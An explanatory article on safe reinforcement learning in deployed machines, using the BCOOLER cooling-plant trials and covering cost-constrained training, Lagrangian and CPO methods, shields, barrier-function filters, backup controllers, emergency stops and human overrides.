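# Safe reinforcement learning in deployed systems: action constraints, kill switches and human overrides

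## Learned policies and the ways to restrain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score, called the reward. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In modern systems, the policy usually uses a neural network. The method became famous through board games, especially through AlphaGo, which mastered Go. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare among its later uses, where a bad action has more serious consequences than losing a game.

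Standard reinforcement learning does nothing to prevent a policy from taking bad actions. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) reviewed the algorithms best suited to controlling machines without a prior model of their behavior, and noted that these come "without any safety guarantees". Any safety a deployed system has comes mostly from safeguards built around the policy.

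### A decision every five minutes

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a cooling-plant controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tried at a university campus and at a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Such a plant chills water and pumps it around the buildings. Normally a fixed set of hand-written rules, the Sequence of Operations, sets how cold the water should be, how fast it should flow and how many machines should run.

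Every five minutes BCOOLER receives an observation of 50 sensor readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. It responds with an action of 12 settings, including a target temperature for each of three chillers and the number of cooling towers to run. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using less energy gives a higher reward.

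To choose an action, the policy takes the latest observation and generates about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings. For each candidate, ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next fifteen minutes and the plant readings that must stay within limits. The policy discards candidates predicted to breach a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalizing candidates on which the networks disagree. The networks retrain daily on the data collected so far, which grows by only about 300 examples a day.

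In 5% of decisions, BCOOLER explores by drawing at random from the surviving candidates, favouring those that look promising but about which the networks disagree. Without exploration it could hardly learn. The old rules had made the same choices over and over, so months of plant records showed very little about what other choices would do. The team had ten times as much of this older data as data produced by BCOOLER, but ended up ignoring it and training only on BCOOLER's own.

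Exploration is also the first source of danger. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts, before it has learned what to do, and might hit someone. BCOOLER's exploration is much more restricted, since it chooses only among actions that have already passed its checks.

The textbook model of such a loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. There is also a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The aim is the policy with the highest expected value of

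r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Real equipment meets this assumption only roughly, because scale builds up inside heat exchangers and sensors drift out of calibration. Luo and colleagues concede that their 50 readings may not satisfy it.

### Why nobody can read a trained network

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that turn inputs into outputs, until its prediction errors on past data are small, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Judging by the published layer sizes, each of BCOOLER's ten networks has roughly 800,000 weights, and none of them stands for a statement like "at low load, two chillers waste power". An engineer who prints out every weight still has to run the network to learn what it will output. For safety purposes, a policy is opaque when people cannot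 tell from inspecting it how it will behave in untested situations.

The BCOOLER team's early networks predicted the plant's behaviour well by the usual measure, average error on recorded data. But when the team changed one setting at a time, for instance the chiller temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit or the number of chillers from two to one, the predictions did not change at all. The networks had been predicting from the sensor readings alone, without using the actions, which works on records in which the actions hardly vary but is useless for choosing between actions. The team fixed the fault by reducing the inputs and splitting the network into parts, and from then on used a large set of such tests to decide whether to deploy a new model.

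Testing therefore makes a learned policy less opaque, but the engineers found this fault because they already knew how energy use should respond to an extra chiller. Each test checked one relationship at one operating point. Much larger networks are even less well understood. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of a team that studies the insides of language models, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Methods exist for verifying neural controllers mathematically, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees.

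### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

Subtracting reward for bad outcomes is the obvious way to restrain a policy that maximises reward, but it fails if the penalty is too small. OpenAI considers a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip earns 10 and a collision costs 100. If reckless driving lets the car finish two more trips an hour but causes one more collision every ten hours, the car earns an extra 20 an hour and pays an extra 10 in fines, so a policy that has learned its task well will drive recklessly.

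One can raise the fine, of course. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show with a small example that sometimes no fine is the right size. The task is to make cos(x) as small as possible, with x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit, say 0.5. The best permitted answer is x = π/6. Now drop the limit and minimise a penalised sum instead:

cos(x) + c·sin(x)

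For any penalty weight c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1, double the limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin(x) is well below the limit but cos(x) takes its worst value. No value of c yields π/6, because the penalised curve is concave and its lowest point is therefore always at an end.

They designed that example to fail, and for convex problems, which have no such bulges, the right weight gives the right answer. But problems involving neural networks are rarely convex. Nobody knows the right weight beforehand, either. In one experiment that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs. Luo and colleagues had the same problem with the cooling system. Facility managers could say whether a situation broke a rule, but the team found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" from them.

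A more basic limitation, which better tuning does not fix, is that a penalty acts only during training. In a situation that training never covered, the penalty is no longer there to stop the finished policy from acting unsafely.

### The layers of restraint, in the order an action meets them

Engineers therefore add restraints of other kinds. Most systems have several, and they differ in how much they need to know about the equipment.

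The earliest restraint is applied during training, before the policy enters service. Instead of using a fixed penalty, the designers define a cost, such as minutes spent above a safe temperature, and train the policy to keep its expected total cost under a set limit. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, with such a limit is called a constrained MDP.) This requires a way to measure the cost at each step, and it constrains only the average. A policy that breaches its limit ten times in one run out of a hundred has the same average as one that breaches it once in every ten runs. That may be acceptable for energy or wear, but not for the torque on a robot's joint. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that exceeding a torque limit even once can do irreversible damage.

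Once the policy is running, the controller first checks each proposed action against the action constraints, which are fixed limits on what the policy may command. BCOOLER, for example, could only set a chiller to between 40 and 52°F. Checking such a constraint requires only the proposed action and perhaps a few current readings, and it happens before the command leaves the controller. Because the constraint applies to the controller's own output, the controller can guarantee that it holds. BCOOLER had 59 of these constraints. It also had 24 limits on later sensor readings, which the team could not guarantee because weather and earlier actions also affect water temperature. Some combinations of action constraints left no permitted action, and the engineers had to work out with Trane which ones were necessary.

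A safety filter sits outside the policy, checks each proposed action against a model of how the system will respond, and replaces unsafe actions, ideally with the nearest safe alternative. It has to look ahead because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains, an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a crash. The safe set is the set of states from which some sequence of actions can still keep the system out of danger, and the filter is meant to keep the system inside it. Shields are filters that engineers compute from a written safety rule using formal methods.

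Filters work without any knowledge of how the policy works, which makes them attractive when the policy is opaque. The robot filter in *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) wraps around any learned policy, without retraining, and enforces limits on position, speed, torque and collisions at every control cycle. But a filter does need a good model of the equipment. BCOOLER's look-ahead check used the same learned networks that chose the actions, and it discarded a candidate if the predicted reading, plus a margin for disagreement among the networks, exceeded the limit. An error in the networks could therefore corrupt both the choice and the check. The building's own management system, which stood between BCOOLER and the equipment, ran separate safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on.

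The next safeguard is a backup controller, a simple and trusted controller that takes over when the system rejects the learned policy or someone switches the policy off. In aerospace, monitoring an untrusted controller and switching to a backup when needed is called run-time assurance. The monitor needs a clear trigger that comes early enough for the backup to succeed. At the cooling plants, the backup was the old Sequence of Operations, which took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce any action. Hobbs and colleagues stress that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, but they warn that the mechanism is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

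An emergency stop brings the machine to a safe halt, quickly and independently of its normal software. It requires almost no information, since a pressed button or a tripped sensor is enough to cut the power or apply the brakes. Designers commonly wire the button so that a broken wire also halts the machine. An emergency stop is suitable only where halting is safe, as it is for a saw but not for an aircraft in flight. It also usually depends on somebody noticing the danger, so machine builders use it in addition to guards and interlocks. "Kill switch" is a looser term for any means of rapid halting, and with software it may act on a program, an account, a network connection or the hardware.

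A human can override a learned policy at any moment without shutting down the system it controls. At the cooling plants, either DeepMind or Trane could disable BCOOLER whenever its recommendations made them uneasy. The plant then ran under the old rules until someone at Trane manually switched BCOOLER back on. This layer needs the most knowledge of all. The person has to see what the system is doing, recognise that it is wrong, know of something better and have time to act.

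### In the loop and on the loop

People can hold that power in two ways. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it, so it stalls if that person is distracted. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so it carries on even if that person is distracted.

Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, report that the 2016 version of Google's cooling system gave recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out. By 2018 the system was sending commands directly to the plant, though operators could leave AI control at any time. The operators had asked for the change because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and a person who must approve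 each of them will either do little else or stop reading them. Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning is disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the Trane trials as examples, but does not accept this system without a public primary source.

### What can count as evidence

Evidence that these restraints work comes from proofs, simulations and trials on real machines. Proofs offer the strongest conclusions, but they apply only to a model of the system. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, Könighofer and colleagues note, the shield cannot protect against it. Simulations let researchers run a restrained and an unrestrained policy side by side and count the crashes, but a simulator is also a model, and policies trained in one often need special preparation before they work on hardware. Trials on real machines avoid this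 problem, but they are short and few. The BCOOLER trials, for example, covered two sites for three months each, in the mild season between warm and cool weather.

Long-running deployments provide more hours of operation than trials, but the operator usually writes the record, and a year without incidents does not show whether the policy was harmless or the restraints repeatedly stopped it from causing harm. Experiments on human supervisors can assign people to conditions at random, but volunteers who watch a screen for an hour may not behave like a night-shift operator in the third year of the job. Accident investigations reconstruct causes in detail, but they start from failures and do not count the times the same design worked. Incident reports are weaker evidence still, because they depend on someone noticing the event and choosing to report it.

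None of the evidence gathered outside simulation includes a comparison group without safeguards, because nobody operates a dangerous plant without them. The Trane trials compared BCOOLER on alternate days with the old rule-based controller, not with an unrestrained BCOOLER. The team also did not have time to measure the separate contributions of its eight engineering fixes, which included changes to the constraints. Engineers can count how often a filter or a backup intervened, but that is not the number of accidents prevented, because a cautious filter also blocks harmless actions.

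## Theory: training a policy under a cost limit

In a constrained MDP, every step has a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 for each minute in which a cooling plant's water is too warm. Let R(π) be the expected total discounted reward of a policy π, and C(π) its expected total cost, discounted in the same way:

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here E means the average over everything that can vary by chance. The aim is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where the designers choose the limit d. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Engineers often add up the cost of an episode (one run from start to finish) without discounting, as in the examples below.

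The theory goes back to Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays low and throughput high. For a small problem with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy. The unknowns in the linear program are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and both R and C are weighted sums of those frequencies. The best policy needs no memory of earlier steps, but as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, it may have to choose some actions at random to meet the limit exactly.

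In the example from Ramirez and colleagues, no fixed penalty led to the smallest cos(x) with sin(x) at or below 0.5. Choosing x at random avoids this problem if the limit applies only to the average of sin(x). Picking x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half makes the averages of sin(x) and cos(x) both exactly 0.5. This meets the limit, and the average cos(x) is lower than the 0.87 from the best single value of x. A penalty weight of 1 makes these two values of x equally good and better than any value between them. But half the time sin(x) is 1, which is double the limit.

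### The Lagrangian method: a price that moves

Linear programming is impractical for large problems, and nobody knows the exact transition probabilities of real equipment. The usual substitute is the Lagrangian method, which *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes as dominant among methods that learn without a model of the environment. It replaces the limit with a price on cost, λ, known as the Lagrange multiplier:

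L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two steps. With λ held fixed, a standard algorithm improves the policy, using r − λc as the reward. The program then measures the policy's average cost over a batch of episodes and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average cost − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's average cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) started λ at 1 and set the step size η to 0.035 in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With these settings and a limit of 25, a batch with an average cost of 40 raises λ from 1 to 1.525, and a batch with an average cost of 15 lowers it from 1 to 0.65.

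Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, gave conditions under which replacing the cost limit with a penalty, weighted by the right λ, still leads to the best constrained policy. The convergence proofs also assume that λ changes slowly enough for the policy to settle at each value. Neural network training rarely allows that much time, and Spoor and colleagues note that updating λ automatically does not guarantee that the policy will meet the limit.

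A common failure is oscillation. Because λ accumulates past violations, it stays high after the cost has dropped below the limit. The policy becomes overcautious, λ drifts down, and the cost climbs again. One remedy is to update λ with a PID controller, a method from industrial control that also reacts to the current excess and to how fast the cost is growing. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, even PID versions oscillate and often break the limit, because they respond late and depend heavily on their settings. The paper proposes a different control rule and reports up to 74% fewer violations in simulation. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used OmniSafe software library, warns that a large initial value or step size for λ may sacrifice reward, while small ones may let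 the policy violate the limit.

### Constrained Policy Optimization: small steps with a predicted cost

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep every policy produced during training, not only the last one, close to the cost limit. Measuring a new policy's cost requires running it, which is dangerous if the policy is bad, so their method, CPO, predicts the cost from data the old policy has already collected.

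The prediction uses the cost advantage A(s, a), which is how much more future cost follows from taking action a in state s than from doing what the old policy π usually does there. For a candidate policy π′, CPO requires

C(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

with the states drawn from the old policy's experience and the actions from the new policy. This prediction is accurate only if the two policies visit similar states. CPO therefore also keeps the new policy inside a trust region, where its action probabilities differ from the old ones by no more than δ on average. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Among the candidates that pass both tests, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

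Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost of the new policy then satisfies

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where that is largest. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so with a limit of 25 the bound rules out nothing once ε passes about 0.054. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never breaks the limit if training starts below it, but they judged its steps too small to be useful.

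The working algorithm departs further from the theorem by replacing the reward and cost with straight-line approximations, whose slopes it estimates from a finite sample of episodes. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the limit. If an earlier mistake has left no permitted step, the algorithm takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost. To allow for these errors, Achiam and colleagues added a margin to the cost in most of their experiments, equal to a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. CPO stayed close to its limit in their simulations, but the proof does not cover the algorithm's approximations.

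### What an average leaves out

Suppose the limit allows the cooling plant to overheat for an average of 25 minutes a day. One policy lets it overheat for 25 minutes every day. Another causes no overheating on 95% of days and 500 minutes, more than eight hours, on the remaining 5%. The second policy's mean cost is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 500 = 25, the same as the first's, so both meet the limit.

The Lagrangian method cannot distinguish these policies because the standard version adjusts λ using the mean cost of an episode, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) explains. Small batches make the problem worse. In a batch of 20 days, the second policy has a 36% chance of producing no bad days, in which case the measured cost is 0 and λ falls. One bad day gives an average cost of exactly 25, which leaves λ unchanged. It rises only when a batch contains two or more bad days, which happens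 about a quarter of the time.

Even an optimal policy can exceed a limit on average cost in many individual episodes. In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends both. If expected damage must stay at or below 5, an optimal policy moves left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5, but exceeds 5 in a third of episodes and reaches 20 or more in about one in 38. A policy that counts the damage and stops at 5 earns the same average reward and never exceeds 5. However, its state must include the running count, and training under a limit on the average does not favor it over the first policy.

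### Stricter limits and their price

A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens. In the form given by *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold must stay below a set level. If the plant may exceed 25 minutes on at most 1% of days, the policy with the 500-minute failures is no longer acceptable. But the constraint doesn't depend on the size of a violation, so 26 minutes counts the same as 500.

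Chance constraints are also hard to optimise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that standard methods need a constraint that is a sum over steps, and the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is not. Some researchers instead limit the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, which is never smaller than the probability of entering one. Any policy that meets this limit therefore meets a chance constraint with the same threshold, but the limit also excludes some policies that satisfy the chance constraint. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe state in 0.5% of episodes and stays there for ten steps satisfies a 1% chance constraint, but its expected count is 0.05, five times the substitute limit of 0.01.

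Confirming that failures are rare also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of episodes, engineers must watch about 300 episodes without a failure. To be equally confident that it fails in fewer than one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does take the size of a violation into account. It is the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes, and financial firms use it to limit portfolio losses. For the plant with the 500-minute failures, the CVaR is 500 over the worst 5% of days and 250 over the worst 10%, so the policy fails a CVaR limit of 25 either way. But most of the data contributes little to the estimate, and collecting 100 examples from the worst 5% takes 2,000 episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues note that risk measures like this also often break the linear structure that makes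 constrained MDPs solvable, so optimising with them requires specialised algorithms.

The strictest version requires the cost to stay under its limit at every step, with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects this requirement with planetary exploration and healthcare, where it may have to hold even while the policy is learning. A single Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to cost in training, is no longer enough, since cost may be easy to avoid in one state and hard in another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a second neural network to output a multiplier for each state, and proposes a way to keep the training stable. Designers more often enforce such limits with a safety filter.

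A simpler option is to keep the limit on average cost but set it lower than necessary. How much reward this loses depends on the task. In two of Spoor and colleagues' simulated navigation tasks, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut average reward from 22.8 to 6.6 in one and barely changed it in the other. They also found that training methods with an acceptable average cost over ten runs can still produce individual runs that violate the limit.

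### Violations during training

The Lagrangian method aims to satisfy the cost limit by the end of training, but policies may exceed it during training. At first, the policy has not learned which actions incur costs. Later, the multiplier λ can rise too slowly as the policy gains new abilities. Achiam and colleagues saw this when they trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. The robot roughly kept to the limit for about 350 rounds of training because it could not yet run. Once it learned to run, its cost rose sharply, and λ could not adjust fast enough.

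In 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues still listed training without any violations as an open problem. Avoiding every violation requires either very cautious exploration or prior knowledge, such as a model of the equipment or a safe policy to start from. Such cautious exploration slows learning and may leave the policy with a mediocre solution.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) present a method that makes each update as close as possible to the one that would most improve the reward, subject to a condition that stops the estimated violation of the limit from growing. They prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by no more than a small margin, which depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes sampled. The method covers chance constraints as well as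 average costs.

The data requirement is severe. For a network with n adjustable parameters, the number of episodes per update must be at least

2n·B²·log(4n/p) / e²

where B bounds each component of a sampled gradient, e is the tolerated sampling error and p is the accepted probability of failure per update. A small network with 10,000 parameters, B = 1, e = 0.1 and p = 0.001 would need about 35 million episodes for each update. Over 100 updates, the guarantee would then hold with a probability of at least 90%. Mestres and colleagues did train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone with a version of the method, but they acknowledge that this version does not meet all the assumptions of the proof. They trained in simulation, where a violation does no physical damage, and then put the finished policies on the machines.

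### When conditions change

A policy that meets its cost limit at the end of training does so only for the conditions it trained in, because the expected cost C(π) is an average over particular starting states and transition probabilities. Suppose the 500-minute failures occur on very hot days, which made up 5% of the training data. In a summer with twice as many very hot days, the same policy's mean cost rises from 25 to 50. The multiplier λ cannot correct for this because, like any penalty, it acts only during training.

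Kushwaha and colleagues treat uncertainty about the environment as a separate problem, called robust reinforcement learning, in which designers specify a range of possible environments and train the policy for the worst of them. This usually reduces performance somewhat in ordinary conditions, and it gives no assurance about conditions outside the range. Engineers can also continue training after deployment so that λ adapts to new conditions, but λ rises only after the plant has overheated.

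## Theory: filters that block unsafe actions

Unlike a cost limit, a safety filter can prevent violations both during training and after deployment. The hard part is working out which actions are unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), one of the first papers on shields, showed how to do this automatically from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

### Computing a shield as a game

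Engineers start with a safety rule, such as "the drone never hits a building". If the rule involves time, as in "answer every request within five seconds", software adds a clock or other memory to the state. Either kind of rule then becomes a list of unsafe states that the system must never enter. A rule like "the drone eventually reaches its destination" cannot be written this way, because no finite stretch of flight breaks it. But Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can at least stop the drone from draining its battery before it arrives.

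The engineers also need a model of the environment, which can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the delivery address. The shield computation treats this model as a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment, as its opponent, then picks any outcome the model allows. The result therefore holds for the drone in any wind the model allows.

In an example adapted from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone moves one cell north or east at each step, but the wind may push it diagonally northeast instead. A building fills column 5 from row A to row D.

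| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | | | | | |
| **D** | | | | | building |
| **C** | | | | 1 | building |
| **B** | | | 2 | 1 | building |
| **A** | | 3 | 2 | 1 | building |

The numbers show the round in which the algorithm marks a cell as dangerous. In round 1, it marks the cells where every action could end in the building. From 4A, for example, a move east hits the building, and the wind can carry a move north into 5B. Cell 4D stays clear because a move north from there ends in 4E or 5E, which are both clear. In round 2, the algorithm treats the marked cells as part of the building and marks 3A and 3B. In round 3, it marks 2A. Round 4 adds nothing, so the algorithm has reached a fixed point and stops. The remaining clear cells are the safe set.

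The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in the safe set. From 1A, it blocks a move east because that could take the drone to 2A, even though the crash would still be four moves away. Every safe cell has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another safe cell, so a drone that starts in the safe set stays there under any policy. The shield also blocks no more than it has to, so a policy that never risks a crash flies exactly as it would without a shield.

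### Offering a list or overwriting a choice

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that takes the model and the safety rule and automatically produces a yes-or-no mask over the actions at every training step. Several popular learning algorithms have versions that accept such a mask. A pre-shield is harder to add to algorithms that have no such version.

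A post-shield lets the policy choose an action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. This works with almost any algorithm, but it can distort learning. Suppose the drone's policy proposes east, the shield substitutes north, and the drone earns a reward. If the training program credits that reward to "east", the policy learns to keep proposing a move the shield blocks. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the drone actually took. They also suggest replacing an unsafe action with a similar one, or with the policy's second choice, so that the shield disturbs exploration less.

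### Filters for vehicles and robots

For machines that move continuously, engineers usually describe the safe set with a formula. Take a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle at speed v, with a gap d in front of it and brakes that slow it by b metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the safe set consists of all states with

d ≥ v²/(2b)

At 10 m/s, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the vehicle needs at least 10 m.

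A predictive safety filter tests a proposed action by simulating that action followed by a backup plan, such as full braking. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. The vehicle would travel 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s. Full braking from that speed takes 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 m, so the filter allows the acceleration only if the gap is at least about 11.4 m. At 11 m, the vehicle may hold its speed for another tenth of a second but may not accelerate.

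The filter repeats this check every 0.1 seconds. If a proposed action fails, the vehicle brakes, and the previous check has already confirmed that it has room to stop. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies a filter of this kind to a simulated car, for which stopping is always a safe way to end. Other predictive filters search for a safe trajectory instead of relying on one fixed backup plan.

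A control barrier function makes the vehicle slow down gradually as it nears the edge of the safe set. It is a function h that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. For the vehicle, h = d − v²/(2b), the spare distance left after an emergency stop. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where the designers choose α > 0. The spare distance may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. For the vehicle, this inequality limits the acceleration a to

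a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate at 2 m/s² when the gap is 24 m, but must hold its speed or slow down when the gap is 20 m. At 15 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 10 m it must brake fully. A larger α permits later braking. With α = 10, the vehicle may still accelerate at 2 m/s² when the gap is 11.4 m, as it may under the predictive check.

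If the policy proposes a command that breaks the inequality, the filter finds the permitted command closest to it:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For many machines the inequality is linear in the command u, which makes this a quadratic program that a computer can solve quickly at every control cycle. Finding a valid h is harder, because at every state in the safe set, at least one available command must satisfy the inequality, as full braking does for the vehicle. For a humanoid robot with 29 joints, there is no simple formula like the one for the vehicle's stopping distance.

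Reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set instead of relying on someone to propose one. It gives each state s a value V(s), the worst harm that will occur from there even under the best possible control:

V(s) = max{harm(s), min over actions of V(next state)}

Harm is positive in a failure and zero or negative otherwise, so the safe set contains every state with V(s) ≤ 0. As in the drone example, the calculation works backwards from failures until the values stop changing. If harm is defined as minus the gap, V for the vehicle is v²/(2b) − d, which gives the same safe set as before.

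The Simplex design, a form of run-time assurance, gives the backup controller full control, rather than adjusting the policy's command, whenever the next action could take the machine outside the region the backup can handle. Engineers have tested such designs in flight. The policy usually regains control only once the machine is well inside the safe region, because the two controllers might alternate many times a second if a single threshold governed both switches. Simplex doesn't need to search for the closest safe command, but it can be more restrictive. If the backup can only brake, it must take over while there is still room to stop, even if the vehicle could steer around the obstacle.

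### A wrong number in the model

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. With a gap of 11.5 m, the predictive filter still approves the acceleration because its model calculates a required distance of 11.4 m, but the vehicle needs 14.0 m. It brakes as hard as it can and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h. Refusing the acceleration would not have prevented the collision, since stopping from 10 m/s on that road takes 12.5 m. The vehicle was already outside the true safe set, although the filter's model placed it inside.

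The proof behind the filter is still correct for the modelled vehicle, but the real vehicle has weaker brakes than the model assumes. The proof also assumes that the sensor reports are accurate. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera system recognises an obstacle.

Designers can assume weaker braking. A filter designed for braking at 4 m/s² is safe on both roads, but on the dry road it requires a gap 2.6 m longer than necessary before it allows the acceleration. Assuming 2 m/s², as on ice, raises the required gap to 27 m in all weather.

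Designers also have to decide what the filter does when no safe action exists, either because the model was wrong or because something unexpected pushed the machine out of the safe set. The quadratic program then has no solution. A common fallback is a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead trained a humanoid robot's filter to pick the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. After a hard push, the robot stops trying to balance and falls away from a nearby person.

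### Shields that allow some risk

Planning for the worst possible outcome can rule out every action. A drone cannot completely rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically, and any sensor may fail. Probabilistic shields therefore allow a small chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps. The number must be finite because even a tiny constant risk per step makes failure practically certain over unlimited time. Risk also accumulates from one period to the next, so a plant with a 1% risk of failure every hour would have a 21% risk over a day.

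A common rule is to allow an action if the safest possible behavior afterwards would still keep the risk within the limit. Könighofer and colleagues show how this goes wrong. At each of four steps, an agent chooses between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk of disaster, and the total risk must not exceed 10%. The shield allows the risky action at the first step, because the agent could take the harmless action from then on. If the agent survives, the same reasoning allows the risky action at the second, third and fourth steps. A policy that takes it every time has a total risk of

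1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

The rule assumes that the policy will behave as safely as possible from the next step onwards, but nothing makes it do so. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that older probabilistic shields give no safety guarantee for this kind of reason. In one test problem, a power-management task with a 1% limit, such a shield left the probability of failure at 48%, the same as with no shield.

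A shield that remembers past risks solves the four-step example. One risky action uses up the 10% limit, and after that the shield allows only harmless actions. But Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and avoid restricting any safe policy.

The proof uses an example that works roughly like this. A coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and an action that always ends in disaster. The probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one room meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always ends in disaster. When an agent in the left room proposes the disastrous action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right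 room. Allowing the action in both rooms lets through the policy that always fails, while blocking it in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

Designers therefore have to choose between guaranteeing safety and never interfering with a safe policy. The optimistic shield in Heck and colleagues' paper assumes that the policy would have acted safely in the other room. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it allows the disastrous action in both rooms. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst case and blocks the action in both rooms. In their tests, it was as restrictive as a shield that permits no risk. A third type, the saturated shield, might permit the action in the left room but not in the right. It is safe, and permitting any additional policy would make it unsafe.

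Heck and colleagues build shields that approach this third type by adding permitted choices one at a time from a log and checking after each addition that the worst permitted policy still meets the limit. The shield can also learn while the system runs. It blocks an unfamiliar risky choice the first time and may allow it in later episodes. Updating the shield mid-episode can break the guarantee, even if each version is safe by itself.

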